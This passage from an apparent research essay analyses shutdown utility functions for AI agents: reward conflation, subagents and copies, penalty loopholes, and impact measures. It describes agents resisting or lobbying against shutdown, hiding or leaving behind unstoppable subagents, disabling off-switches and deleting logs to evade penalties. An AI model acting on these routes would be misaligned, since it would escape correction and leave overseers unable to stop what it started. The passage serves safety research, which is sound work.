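or $9r_{\text{off}}$ when $\gamma = 0.9$. They found this much less stable in practice. For an agent that people can restart, it has a further problem, because the formula assumes that the agent stays off forever. A training program that paid the full sum at every shutdown would again be paying a bonus for each one.

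### What a trained agent may learn to value

An agent rewarded for each press might come to value the button itself. Goldstein and Robinson also mention that it might learn to maximise the number of times it shuts down. They call this goal misgeneralization, where an agent learns a different goal from the one its designers intended. But if the agent can shut down repeatedly, more shutdowns earn more reward. Better learning would then make the problem worse, so the designer has to change the reward.

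Valuing the button is a different mistake. If every press in training shuts the agent down, the rewards fit the goal of having the button pressed as well as the goal of being off. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports an experiment with a similar ambiguity. An agent in a maze got a reward for every chest it opened, and each chest needed a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the experimenters provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures in a corner of the screen that showed the keys it already held.

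*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same maze to separate training levels that distinguish the two goals from levels that don't. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves much like one that wants only chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours to collect keys. The equivalent for shutdown would be to include some disconnected buttons in training and give no reward for pressing them.

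Goldstein and Robinson suggest building the shutdown goal deeper into the learning process, and they cite Martin and colleagues' negative rewards as an example. The reward then doesn't depend on the button, which removes one wrong thing for the agent to value. However, the theorems describe agents defined as maximising their expected rewards, and a trained agent can learn some other goal that happened to produce high rewards in training.

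Thorstad reviews a result by Krakovna and Kramár that seems to make the problem worse. An agent faces a situation it never met in training, where it can shut down permanently or move to other unfamiliar states, including a recurring state, which it can keep returning to. If a reward function makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the rewards of the off state and the recurring state gives a function under which shutting down is no longer best, provided the agent discounts the future only slightly. If the agent is equally likely to have learned either function, the chance that it favours shutdown is at most one half, and each additional recurring state lowers that chance.

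Thorstad rejects the assumption that the two functions are equally likely, because current systems apply what they have learned to similar situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. His objection is convincing for ordinary cases. The result also doesn't apply directly to an agent trained with a shutdown reward, since that agent has already encountered the off state in training.

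### Credit for getting closer to shutdown

An agent can also go wrong because its reward function includes credit for progress. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, examine reward functions that confuse what people want for its own sake with what they want because it leads there. Let $r$ be the true reward of each state, and let $V_*$ be its value, which also counts the rewards that an optimal agent can expect afterwards. A proxy reward $\hat r$ conflates the two if, for some $c > 0$ and some constant $k$,

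$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*,$$

where $\beta$, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1.

The paper's example has three states. A common state gives a reward of 0, an instrumental goal gives −1 and a terminal goal gives a large reward $M$. When the agent tries to leave the common state, it succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. At the instrumental goal, it can stay or move to the terminal goal, from which it returns to the common state. The agent maximises its average reward per step.

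Suppose $M = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Moving on whenever possible earns about 0.97 a step. Now suppose the proxy wrongly assigns a reward of 5 to the instrumental goal but is otherwise correct. Under the proxy, moving on earns about 1.03 a step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 a step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads to this result if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough.

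They also show how a reward function can end up with such a mistake. Many systems learn rewards from people's choices between short stretches of behaviour. People may choose a stretch because of where it leads, but a common learning method assumes they are judging only the rewards within it. If people compare single steps and there is unlimited data, the method learns $V_*$ as the reward, up to a constant. In the three-state example with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent then stays at the instrumental goal whenever $M$ is above about 1.01.

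Marklund and colleagues apply this to shutdown in a one-paragraph argument, without an experiment. If people ultimately want the agent to shut down, they value steps towards shutdown. A reward function that conflates reward with value gives the agent reward for taking those steps, so the agent may stay on to keep collecting it.

The closest measured case that Marklund and colleagues cite comes from a 2018 study of Atari games by Ibarz and colleagues. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to cross a ladder to fetch a key and complete the level, which ends the game. Agents trained on a learned reward function stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues caution that their exact definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems, so the Atari result supports the general mechanism more than the theorem.

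The way the designer rewards shutdown affects how serious this problem is. Suppose an agent is next to its off-button, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and the true reward is a one-off bonus $B$ on the step after it presses the button. Being in that state has a value of $0.9B$, so the conflated reward is $0.9\beta B$ a step. Staying forever is worth $9\beta B$, while pressing now is worth $0.9\beta B + 0.9B$, so the agent stays on if $\beta$ is greater than $1/9$.

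If the true reward is instead $b$ for every step spent off, the value of standing next to the button is $9b$ and the value of being off is $10b$. The conflated reward per step is $9\beta b$ next to the button and $b + 9\beta b$ in the off state. The reward is always higher in the off state, so the agent presses the button whatever the degree of conflation. This works only if the training program credits the steps spent off. If it gives the off state zero by default, any positive credit for standing next to the button keeps the agent on.

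## Subagents, copies and processes left running

A reward for every step spent off gives an agent a reason to stop, but the designer still has to decide what else must stop with it. The variable $S$ in Carey and Everitt's model covers the agent's subagents, but it is unclear from their definition whether, for example, a program left running on the building site's crane counts as one. The agent will usually have started such programs before anyone asks it to stop.

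### Why the first action has to count

If $U_S$ looks only at the final action, an agent that has built an unstoppable successor can still shut itself down and collect the full $c_{\text{high}}$. Soares and colleagues therefore let $U_S$ depend on the first action as well. Let $q(a_1)$ be the probability of a press after the first action $a_1$, let $v_N(a_1)$ be the task utility the agent can expect if no press comes, and let $v_S(a_1)$ be the shutdown utility it can expect after a press. The first action is then worth

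$$(1-q(a_1))\,v_N(a_1) + q(a_1)\,v_S(a_1),$$

and an unstoppable successor lowers the second term. The function has to score the two actions together, because an agent that makes a copy and then stops it after the press has left nothing running.

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is about to write software to control all the heavy machinery on a construction project. It could write the software so that the machines come to a safe halt when someone presses the button, but this takes extra work. With this formula, the agent does the work if the expected gain in shutdown utility exceeds the expected loss in task utility. (A compensating term that makes the agent indifferent to the press removes this incentive again, however heavily $U_S$ penalises unstoppable machines.)

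They leave open how much time and effort an agent should spend on staying stoppable. They reject "at all costs" because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down if asked.

### Which systems have to stop

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, describes a hypothetical agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a network. These could count as one agent or seventeen, and the paper discusses whether to count by model type, by instance or by shared goals. A designer of a shutdown function has a similar problem, since $U_S$ needs a rule for which running systems belong to the agent. Neither Soares and colleagues nor Carey and Everitt give one, so it is worth trying three simple rules based on code, origin and goals.

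Under a code rule, the agent is off when every system running the same code has stopped. This misses a successor with different code, such as a completely new program that the site agent writes to finish the building. The rule also covers unrelated systems. If a tutoring company in another city uses the same AI model, its tutor would have to stop too before the site agent counted as off.

It isn't clear what "the same code" means for a modern AI system. *How to Count AIs* notes that a copy may include only the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the weights and its standing instructions, or the entire conversation so far. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* gives the example of a debate between two AIs with a third as judge. All three are the same AI if the test is shared original weights, only the debaters are the same if it is similar prompts, and all three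 are different if it is training incentives.

The same post mentions a monitor trained from the same base model as the agent it watches. A code rule based on shared weights would require the monitor to stop along with the agent, just when people need to check whether the agent has left anything running.

An origin rule requires every system the agent created to stop. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, suggests a clause that would penalise any unstoppable subagent "originally created by the agent". He warns that designers would have to define both that phrase and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible. On a narrow reading, the rule doesn't cover a contractor the agent hires to finish the building, or another company's AI service that the agent has paid in advance to continue the work, because the agent created neither.

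A designer could widen "created" to "caused to act", but the rule would then cover many harmless processes. Suppose the agent scheduled a nightly backup of the site's payroll months ago. The site manager probably wants the backups to continue. Holtman describes an agent that has started and subsidises a hobby club, whose members enjoy building petrol engines for the agent's cars. The agent can stop paying the subsidy, but Holtman asks whether it has the right to disband the club and, if so, whether it must also stop the members from founding another club with their own money.

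A goal rule requires every system pursuing the agent's goal to stop. This covers the rewritten successor and the contractor, but it wrongly includes independent systems with the same goal. If the site agent's goal is to build homes in the city, the agent would have to stop every other home builder there.

The goal rule can also miss systems that work on only part of the task. A simple program that lifts whatever arrives at the crane might not have a goal about the building. Holtman's main example is an agent that runs a car factory and must stop making petrol cars once people press a button. Before then, it could set up a subagent that makes only petrol engines. The factory's shutdown function counts finished cars, so the engine line can run forever without a penalty.

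Combining origin and goal works better. A system would have to stop if the agent started it and it continues the agent's work. This test covers the rewritten successor and the contractor, but not the independent builder. It covers the engine line only if parts of the work count, and then it might also cover the payroll backup, since the builders need to be paid. The agent can't switch off a contractor, so it can only cancel the contract.

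Holtman considers using property boundaries to avoid some of these questions. Designers would keep the agent's processes separate from other people's, then define stopping as minimising basic physical quantities, such as motion, in the parts of the world the agent owns. Nobody would have to judge a system's code or goals. However, the agent doesn't own a server it rents, and it could transfer the crane to another company just before shutting down. The designer would need rules about rentals and transfers, which again raises the question of what the agent started.

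Carey and Everitt write that obedience is not "value-laden", meaning its definition doesn't depend on what people value, though the agent must understand what shutdown is. The payroll backup and the hobby club make this doubtful, because whether a leftover process should stop depends partly on whether people want it to continue. Carey and Everitt do recognise that switching off one system may be ineffective if it has outsourced its work to other agents, and they cite Orseau's *The Multi-slot Framework* (2014), a formal model for multiple, copiable AIs.

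They also say that an agent should ideally stop influencing the world and "responsibly return control back to the user". The agent could start by giving the site manager a list of everything it has started, so that the manager can choose what stays on. This would settle the payroll question without a general rule, but only if the agent has an incentive to make the list complete.

### Penalties and the search for loopholes

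A designer could add another penalty for each missed case, such as one for building agents without shutdown buttons. Soares and colleagues object to this, as they do to penalties for tampering with the button, because the agent keeps its motive and looks for whatever the definition misses.

Suppose the site agent values every finished floor, including floors finished after its own shutdown. The designer subtracts $K$ if it leaves behind a system that meets the definition of an unstoppable subagent. For each possible design $d$, let $F(d)$ be the number of extra floors it would finish, and let $m(d)$ be 1 if it meets the definition and 0 if it doesn't. The agent chooses the design with the highest value of

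$$F(d) - K\,m(d).$$

A design that escapes the definition has a penalty of zero whether $K$ is a thousand or a million. If any such design finishes even one extra floor, the agent prefers it to leaving nothing behind. More capable agents can search more designs, so they are more likely to find one.

Soares and colleagues think programmers have already made a mistake if they build a system that searches for ways to harm them, even if the search fails. The programmers should instead have built a system that has no reason to search. A penalty might still restrain a weak agent that can think of only a few designs, but their argument concerns agents that may be cleverer than the people writing the definitions.

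By contrast, an agent whose only goal is to be off gains nothing from extra floors, so $F(d)$ no longer affects the comparison and the agent has no reason to leave a builder behind. This is a good argument for making $U_S$ the agent's whole goal after a press, instead of adding penalties to its ordinary goal.

But such an agent can still have a reason to look for loopholes. Suppose it made a copy abroad while it was pursuing $U_N$, and $U_S$ now requires every system it owns to stop. Finding and stopping the copy might be slow and uncertain, while transferring ownership of the server might take a minute. If both satisfy the definition of "off", the agent has a reason to choose the transfer, because it is more likely to succeed. The copy would then go on running, even though the agent doesn't care whether the copy finishes the building.

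The agent may also want new subagents to help get itself shut down. Goldstein and Robinson describe an agent that people have promised to shut down only if it produces enough paperclips. Although it doesn't value paperclips for their own sake, it has a reason to build subagents that specialise in parts of the production process. Goldstein and Robinson warn that these could be dangerous if they don't seek shutdown themselves. A penalty for building them would again compete with a motive to build them, and the agent would benefit from finding a design the penalty misses.

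### When the agent counts too much as itself

Defining the agent very broadly to avoid missing copies can be dangerous. Goldstein and Robinson describe an agent that identifies with all its copies and might destroy the world to shut them down. It could have this motive even if no other copies exist, because it can't be sure that they don't. *The Artificial Self*, a discussion of identity in AI systems, notes that people can copy an AI without its knowledge.

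Suppose the agent thinks that each of 1,000 servers has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of running a hidden copy. The probability that there are no hidden copies is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37. If the agent's goal is for every copy to be off, pressing its own button gives it about a 37% chance of success, even if the button always works. It can improve its chances by first inspecting or disabling the servers. An agent that wants only the system on the office computer to be off has no such reason to delay.

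If the utility function also requires similar versions of the agent to be off, the problem gets worse, because people might train a similar model next year. To prevent that, the agent would have to control what people do after it has shut down.

A designer who states the goal in ordinary language may not control how the agent interprets it. *The Artificial Self* reports that different language models tend to favour different identities, and that expectations about identity can affect a model even through seemingly unrelated conversation. One model might therefore take "shut yourself down" to mean ending one conversation, while another might take it to mean stopping every running instance. A written utility function can specify the agent's boundary directly, but the designer must then solve the attribution problem.

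Even an agent that cares only about its own shutdown might try to shut down others. Conitzer shows how this could depend on its decision theory, the rule it uses to choose between actions. An agent using causal decision theory judges an action by the effects it would have. An agent using evidential decision theory judges an action by the outcome it should expect on learning that it had taken that action. An agent using functional decision theory chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in similar agents.

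Suppose many similar AIs are trying to shut down, and the agent is certain that the others will all make the same choice it does. Its attempt has a 90% chance of success without help and a 97% chance with it. Stopping to help the others delays its own attempt and lowers its chance by 2 percentage points. If the agent helps, it should expect the others to help too, so its chance is 95%. If it doesn't, it should expect no help, so its chance is 90%. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends helping, as does functional decision theory if the others run the same procedure.

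Under causal decision theory, the agent should shut down at once. Its choice doesn't cause the others to help, so whatever they do, helping them leaves it 2 percentage points worse off. Conitzer worries that, before shutting down, an agent following either of the other theories might interfere with AI systems whose operators want them to keep running.

He suggests that the goal "to shut yourself down without outside help from other AIs" might be enough to prevent this, because the agent would have no reason to hope for help that didn't contribute to its goal. But the restriction could exclude ordinary ways of shutting down. If an AI manages the power supply in a data centre, an agent there may need its cooperation to switch off. An agent that has to stop its subagents may also need them to obey its signal, and the designer would have to decide whether their obedience counts as outside help.

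Conitzer admits that these worries may seem fanciful and doesn't expect today's AI to behave this way. This does little to reassure him, because a shutdown goal is meant for systems that can think broadly at a human level or beyond.

### Would an agent build safe subagents anyway?

Goldstein and Robinson doubt that subagents are a serious problem for promising safety strategies. An agent that builds another agent faces much the same difficulties as human designers. Its subagent might learn the wrong goal, or pursue the right one in an undesirable way. A shutdown-seeking agent would therefore want its subagents to be safe. It might give them a shutdown goal too, since that goal can make agents safe whatever their task.

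The agent has a reason to make sure its subagents don't interfere with its own plans, but people need to be able to stop those subagents, possibly after the agent itself is gone. In the paperclip example, the agent needs its subagents to make enough paperclips for it to be shut down. If they then keep making paperclips for years, the agent loses nothing, because it is already off. Even if it kept a way to stop them, it can no longer use it. The agent also has no alignment problem to solve when it leaves behind a simple program, such as one that runs the crane.

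Thornley replies with reference to his proposed agents, which are neutral about how long they run. He accepts that it is hard to make agents always prefer to create subagents that people can shut down. But making an exact copy of an artificial agent is as easy as copying a long list of numbers, and the copy will have the same neutrality and willingness to shut down. Making a capable copy without these traits would probably require a new training process, which would raise its own alignment problem. Thornley also thinks people could watch for this kind of training more easily than for every possible form of shutdown resistance.

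This reply is strong when the safe disposition is in the weights that the agent copies. If the disposition comes from standing instructions, a copy of the weights alone will lack it. Changing those instructions could also give the copy a different goal without any training. Even a copy that is willing to stop has to receive a request to do so. If the site manager doesn't know about the rented server, an obedient copy can run there indefinitely, and $S$ will not be 0.

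Thornley adds that his agents won't sacrifice anything to make early shutdown less likely, so they won't do so to create subagents covertly, and people will probably notice any attempts. But an agent might make sacrifices to hide a subagent for some other reason. If the site agent values floors finished after its shutdown, it may do so to hide the crane program from a manager who would delete it, since this doesn't change how long the agent itself runs. In some cases hiding a subagent takes no sacrifice, because it runs on a server in another country, where the manager already can't see it.

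### A factory with a second assembly line

Holtman claims that his agent meets all five demands set by Soares and colleagues, including the one about subagents. He tests his designs in a simulated car factory. Before people press the button, the agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. Afterwards, it gets −2 for each petrol car and still gets 1 for each electric car. The agent should therefore switch to electric cars rather than turn itself off, so the experiment tests whether its subagents stop, but not whether the agent shuts down completely.

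The agent can build a second assembly line, run by a subagent that makes only petrol cars. One version of the subagent stops when the main agent sends a signal, and the other never stops. Both take the same resources to build. An agent with no correction to its rewards chooses the stoppable version because it accounts for the penalties it would get after the button is pressed, but it also spends resources lobbying people to delay pressing it. Holtman's compensating term removes the lobbying but leaves the agent indifferent between the two versions. When he reduces the term to 90% of its full size, the agent chooses the stoppable version again but regains a weak incentive to lobby.

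His solution is to keep the full compensation and add another penalty before the press:

$$g_c = \begin{cases}-10{,}000 & \text{if } V_S < \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $V_S$ is the total discounted reward that an agent following the after-press rewards could expect from the current state, and $\tau$ is a minimum that Holtman sets at 5. The penalty applies if the agent reaches a state from which it could no longer do well after a press.

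A calculation for an endless run shows why this works. Each line makes 10 cars a step, and the discount factor is 0.9. After a press, the main line can earn 10 a step by making electric cars, but an unstoppable petrol line loses 20, for a total of −10 a step. This makes $V_S = -100$ and triggers the penalty. A stoppable line makes petrol cars for only one more step before the signal takes effect. The factory then earns 10 a step, so $V_S = -10 + 0.9 \times 100 = 80$, and there is no penalty. In the simulation, the agent with this extra term builds the stoppable line.

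The size of such a penalty matters. Holtman discusses a similar penalty of 10,000 for changes to the agent's reward function, and warns that if the penalty is too high, the agent will divert many resources to protecting itself from unlikely dangers such as giant meteorites.

The extra term also works only if the subagent's actions affect the after-press rewards. Those rewards count only finished cars, so an unstoppable engine line doesn't lower $V_S$. Holtman acknowledges that these rewards give none of his agents an incentive to make that line stoppable. To meet the requirement for subagents in general, he assumes that advanced agents will want to keep control of what they build. An agent in an unpredictable world can't be sure which sub-goals it will have later, so it benefits from subagents it can stop and redirect.

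Holtman's mathematical argument therefore doesn't show that his agent meets the demand. The assumption is plausible while the main agent has work to do, because it might have another use for the engine line. An agent about to switch off has no further use for the line. It may have built the line with a stop function, but it will use that function only if $U_S$ rewards doing so. It also has to send the signal before switching itself off.

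A stop function is of little use if the agent can easily disable the button. Holtman advises designers to make sure that pressing or disabling it requires substantial physical resources. In his simulation, the agent leaves the button alone if interfering with it lowers car production by 1% during that step, but presses or disables it if interfering raises production by 1%.

One of Holtman's designs uses a remote operations centre, which regularly sends the agent permission to keep pursuing its ordinary goal. Each message has a digital signature that the agent can't produce without a private key. If the messages stop, the agent acts as if the button had been pressed. To disable the button, it would have to crack the encryption or steal the key, and the centre's security should make both difficult. Holtman also suggests penalising the agent if any object enters a safety zone around its hardware,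 though he admits it might find loopholes in the definition of the zone.

The permission messages could also help with copies. If the program that checks for them is part of the agent, an exact copy includes it. When the centre stops sending messages, the original and its copies all switch to the shutdown function, even if nobody knows where the copies are. This doesn't work for a rewritten successor, because the agent can leave the checking program out.

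Holtman's proposal for the market in components could put stop functions in some of those successors. If society made sure that parts with built-in stop functions were always cheaper, an agent trying to save resources would build its subagents from them. But the site agent can leave a program on the crane without buying any parts, because the crane already has a control unit.

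## Effects that continue after the agent has stopped

Even if every copy, program and contractor stops on request, the effects of their earlier work remain. If an agent powers down while its crane is holding a load over a footpath, the load can still fall on someone.

Soares and colleagues say that how hard it is for an agent to shut down safely depends on what it has already started. If an agent runs on one computer and has barely interacted with the outside world, they can imagine it saving itself to disk and turning off the power. An agent that is halfway through constructing a building can't shut down so easily. Stopping its machinery immediately may be dangerous, but if it has to take down everything it has built, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days. Soares and colleagues add that any policy requiring the agent to dispose of dangerous materials seems vulnerable to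 what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, where an agent satisfies a goal as literally stated but violates its intent. For example, an agent told to get rid of the building site's solvents might pour them into a river.

A designer can't avoid these choices by requiring the agent to have no effects at all after it stops, because no agent could comply. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) point out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that everything an agent does or doesn't do changes the future, if only by rearranging particles, and that these differences grow with time. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. He votes for Alice, partly because he ate apricots instead of biscuits, and she wins. They don't want to call this a high impact, because many small events could have swung such a close election. A shutdown function therefore needs a rule for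 which differences matter and a baseline to compare the actual world with.

### Subtracting impact from utility

Arbital treats the shutdown function as a special case of low impact, the problem of getting an AI to do its job while changing as little else as possible. Armstrong and Levinstein's general formula is

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ is the agent's active goal, $R$ measures its impact and $\mu$ sets how much impact matters. They put an upper limit on $u$, so that the agent can't justify an enormous impact with an enormous gain. For a shutdown function, $u$ could be 1 if $S=0$ and 0 otherwise. The designer then has to choose a baseline, a measure and a weight.

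Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. To give that world a small but real probability, they suggest sending the "on" signal along a wire that passes through an unstable gas, which might interrupt it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal gets through and $\neg X$ the event that it doesn't. The impact is then the difference between the futures the agent expects given $X$ and given $\neg X$. They acknowledge that if the signal failed, people would probably try again. The owner of a building site might also hire another firm, in which case the baseline world would contain a building too.

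For the measure, one of their proposals uses millions or billions of varied facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If $V_w$ is the list of values these facts take in a world $w$, the impact is

$$R = \max_{w}\,\bigl|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\bigr|.$$

The agent only has to estimate how its existence changes the probability of each fact, so nobody has to measure the facts precisely. The hope is that an agent couldn't gain great power without disturbing at least some of them.

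Another proposal is to measure how much information about the future an ideal reasoner would need to detect that the AI had been on. This would be a poor choice for shutdown because an agent penalised for leaving traces has a reason to delete its log files before it stops, and people may need those files to find out what it did.

The weight is also difficult to set. A designer could start with a $\mu$ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a single reduction might take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There may be no safe setting, because even the news that the AI had done something could affect economic policy or the development of AI. This problem affects a shutdown function less, since the agent does not have to deliver anything.

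Their penalty also depends on the agent's own probability estimates. They worry that an agent able to modify itself might change how it makes those estimates, or how it processes the information behind them. It could then lower $R$ without lowering its impact, much as an agent could feed a false reading to a meter of its computing use.

### Two baselines for a hanging load

Suppose the site agent has put up 500 tonnes of building, and the crane is holding another 2 tonnes of steel over the footpath when the site manager asks for a shutdown. A simple measure of impact is the number of tonnes of material that end up in a different place than they would in the baseline world. Assume that without the agent, all the material would still be with the suppliers.

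| What the agent does before switching off | Impact if the baseline is no action from now on | Impact if the baseline is no action from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 502 |
| Lowers the load to the ground | 2 | 502 |
| Dismantles the building and returns everything | 502 | 0 |

The site manager presumably wants the agent to lower the load and then stop, but neither baseline makes this the best option. With "no action from now on", the agent does best to leave the load hanging, and with "no action from the start", it does best to undo the entire project. Any positive weight $\mu$ produces the same ranking, because the agent ends up off in all three cases and so gets the same $u$.

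If the crane's brake is going to fail overnight, the first baseline also includes the accident. Lowering the load would prevent an injury that happens in that baseline, and a broader measure would count this as a further impact. The second baseline also has a problem if, for example, families have already moved into a finished wing. They live somewhere else in that baseline, so moving them out would reduce the agent's measured impact.

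A baseline of "no action from the start" handles a harmful plan already under way better than "no action from now on" does. Suppose that before the request, the agent switched on a pump that will flood a neighbour's basement by morning. If the baseline is no action from now on, the pump keeps running and the basement floods anyway, so the agent isn't penalised for the flood, and switching off the pump counts as an impact. The agent has a reason to switch off the pump if the baseline is no action from the start, because in that case the pump was never switched on and the basement stays dry.

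*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) discusses this conflict. A penalty that compares each action with doing nothing at that moment gives the agent no reason to reverse its good work, but also no reason to stop a harmful process it has already started. The penalty for the pump would have to apply when the agent switched it on, while it was still pursuing its ordinary goal.

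### Preserving the ability to do other things

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, developed a penalty of this kind, called attainable utility preservation. They wanted to limit the damage an agent does while it pursues a reward function that its designers have got wrong. The designers give the agent its main reward function $R$ and a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, R_2, \dots$, which can be random. For each one, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then did its best to maximise $R_i$. With $\varnothing$ standing for doing nothing, the penalty is

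$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \bigl|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\bigr|.$$

The agent then maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}, \qquad \text{Scale}(s) = \sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing).$$

Suppose two auxiliary functions have values of 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing, and 7 and 8 if it takes a certain action. The penalty is $3 + 2 = 5$ and the scale is 16. With $\lambda = 0.67$, an action that earns a reward of 1 is worth about 0.79 after the penalty.

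The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses in order to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. If people are about to turn the agent off, hiding from them would leave it able to achieve more than doing nothing would. A penalty for losses alone would not count this gain.

Comparing the two actions only one step ahead can miss delayed effects. Suppose people will shut the agent down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step it stays on. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second. Disabling the switch immediately therefore incurs a penalty of only 1, instead of the 250 that a comparison with shutdown would give at a discount factor of 0.996. Turner and colleagues fix this by using a model to predict the results of taking the action and then doing nothing for several steps, and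 comparing them with the results of doing nothing throughout.

They tested several versions on five small grids, where an agent could move in four directions or do nothing for up to 20 steps. The agent got a reward of 1 for completing its task. The experimenters subtracted 2 from its performance score for a specific side effect, but the agent never saw this deduction:

- **Options:** pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it.
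- **Damage:** bumping into a person.
- **Correction:** disabling an off-switch that would otherwise end the run after two steps.
- **Offset:** rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, collecting the reward, then putting the vase back on the belt.
- **Interference:** stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

The agents used 30 random auxiliary reward functions, whose values they learned over 6,000 practice runs. An ordinary learning agent without the penalty failed Options, Damage and Correction. An agent that had the full penalty and used a perfect model to look nine steps ahead passed all five tests. In Options, five random auxiliary functions were enough to prevent the side effect.

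The failures of the other versions show what each design choice contributes. A version that compared only one step ahead disabled the off-switch in Correction, as did one that penalised only losses of ability. A version whose baseline was taking no action from the start put the vase back on the belt in Offset, because the vase would have broken without the agent. A version that used the starting state as its baseline stopped the pallet that the person in Interference was supposed to receive. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports the same kind of interference in another small environment.

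*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, later scaled the method up to large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by simple rules. With a single random auxiliary function, their agent completed its task and avoided many side effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the $Q$-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts $\lambda$ while the system runs, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This guarantee is useful for a system that makes thousands of similar decisions, but it gives much less assurance about a single shutdown.

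The method would need changes before a designer could use it in $U_S$. Turner and colleagues want an agent that accepts shutdown without an incentive to shut itself down, whereas $U_S$ has to provide that incentive. In their grids, reaching the goal ended the run and reduced every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty then equalled the scale, leaving a reward of $1-\lambda$, so the agent never reached the goal when $\lambda$ was above 1. An agent that got 1 for switching itself off would also be left with $1-\lambda$, and would stay on when $\lambda$ was above 1. The designer could instead measure how the agent's actions change what the site manager can do, but the agent would then need a good model of the manager.

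### Building a subagent to avoid the penalty

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that an agent can avoid much of an impact penalty by building another agent. His example is a robot on a grid that gets its task reward when any robot steps on a blue button. The penalty measures changes in the first robot's ability to get a robot onto a red button.

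If the baseline is inaction at each step, the robot can build a second robot and program it to wait two turns and then act freely. During those two turns, the second robot can neither help nor hinder, so the first robot's best way to reach the red button is still to walk there. Its measured ability therefore doesn't change, and it incurs no penalty for building the second robot. The first robot then does nothing forever, which matches the baseline exactly, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the second robot does.

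Looking further ahead helps only in some versions. If the comparison assumes that the first robot will follow a certain policy, the first robot can program the second to leave the first robot's ability unchanged as long as the first robot follows that policy, and to act freely otherwise. The first robot then departs from the policy. This trick doesn't work if the assumed policy is to do nothing, because the second robot can't distinguish the assumed situation from the real one.

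With a baseline of no action from the start, the penalty still partly restricts the second robot. Armstrong concludes that subagents let an agent become more powerful than the penalty would allow, but don't let it become weaker. For example, if the first robot gives away its only legs, it can no longer reach the red button by itself and may be penalized. It can avoid the penalty by building a second robot that would go to the red button if ordered to, and then never giving the order. Even without a subagent, an agent can evade a penalty on what it could do by restricting its own future actions.

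This is a particularly serious problem for shutdown, because an agent that has switched itself off does nothing forever. If the penalty compares its actions with doing nothing from now on, its creations can do anything after the shutdown without adding to the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure, which uses billions of facts, is harder to evade because it counts changes to the world whichever machine makes them. A second robot that rebuilt half the city would still raise $R$.

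A commenter on Armstrong's post thinks the loophole exists because the penalty doesn't distinguish subagents from humans. He expects reliable measures for complex environments will have to include details of those environments. Another commenter replies that simple measures already scale to complex environments. But Armstrong's argument requires an environment where the agent can build and program a successor, and a complex environment may not allow that.

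One proposed repair replaces the auxiliary rewards with the agent's own task reward and penalises the agent for becoming better able to earn it. A subagent that kept this ability down would also keep the agent from doing better at its task, so the agent would have much less reason to build one. But the penalty is still zero whenever the agent does nothing. The repair would also do little for $U_S$. After a press, the agent's goal is to be off, and penalising it for becoming better at switching off wouldn't protect anyone under the crane.

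### Requiring that shutdown leave people no worse off

Carey and Everitt take a different approach, based on how the shutdown affects the human. They call an agent cautious if

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0,$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $U_{S=0}$ is the utility the human would get if the agent were shut down, whatever it would otherwise have decided. Zero stands for a neutral outcome.

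The caution condition is meant to rule out an agent that avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt call a human vigilant if they request shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse for them in expectation. Suppose the site agent digs a deep pit beside an occupied house and designs the supports so that only it can keep them stable. Letting it continue has an expected utility of −10 for the site manager, while shutting it down has an expected utility of −100 because the house would probably collapse. A vigilant manager need not request a shutdown, so the agent never has to disobey. But the agent isn't cautious, because the expected utility of shutting it down is below zero. Carey and Everitt prove that if an agent is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant, the human's expected utility can't be negative.

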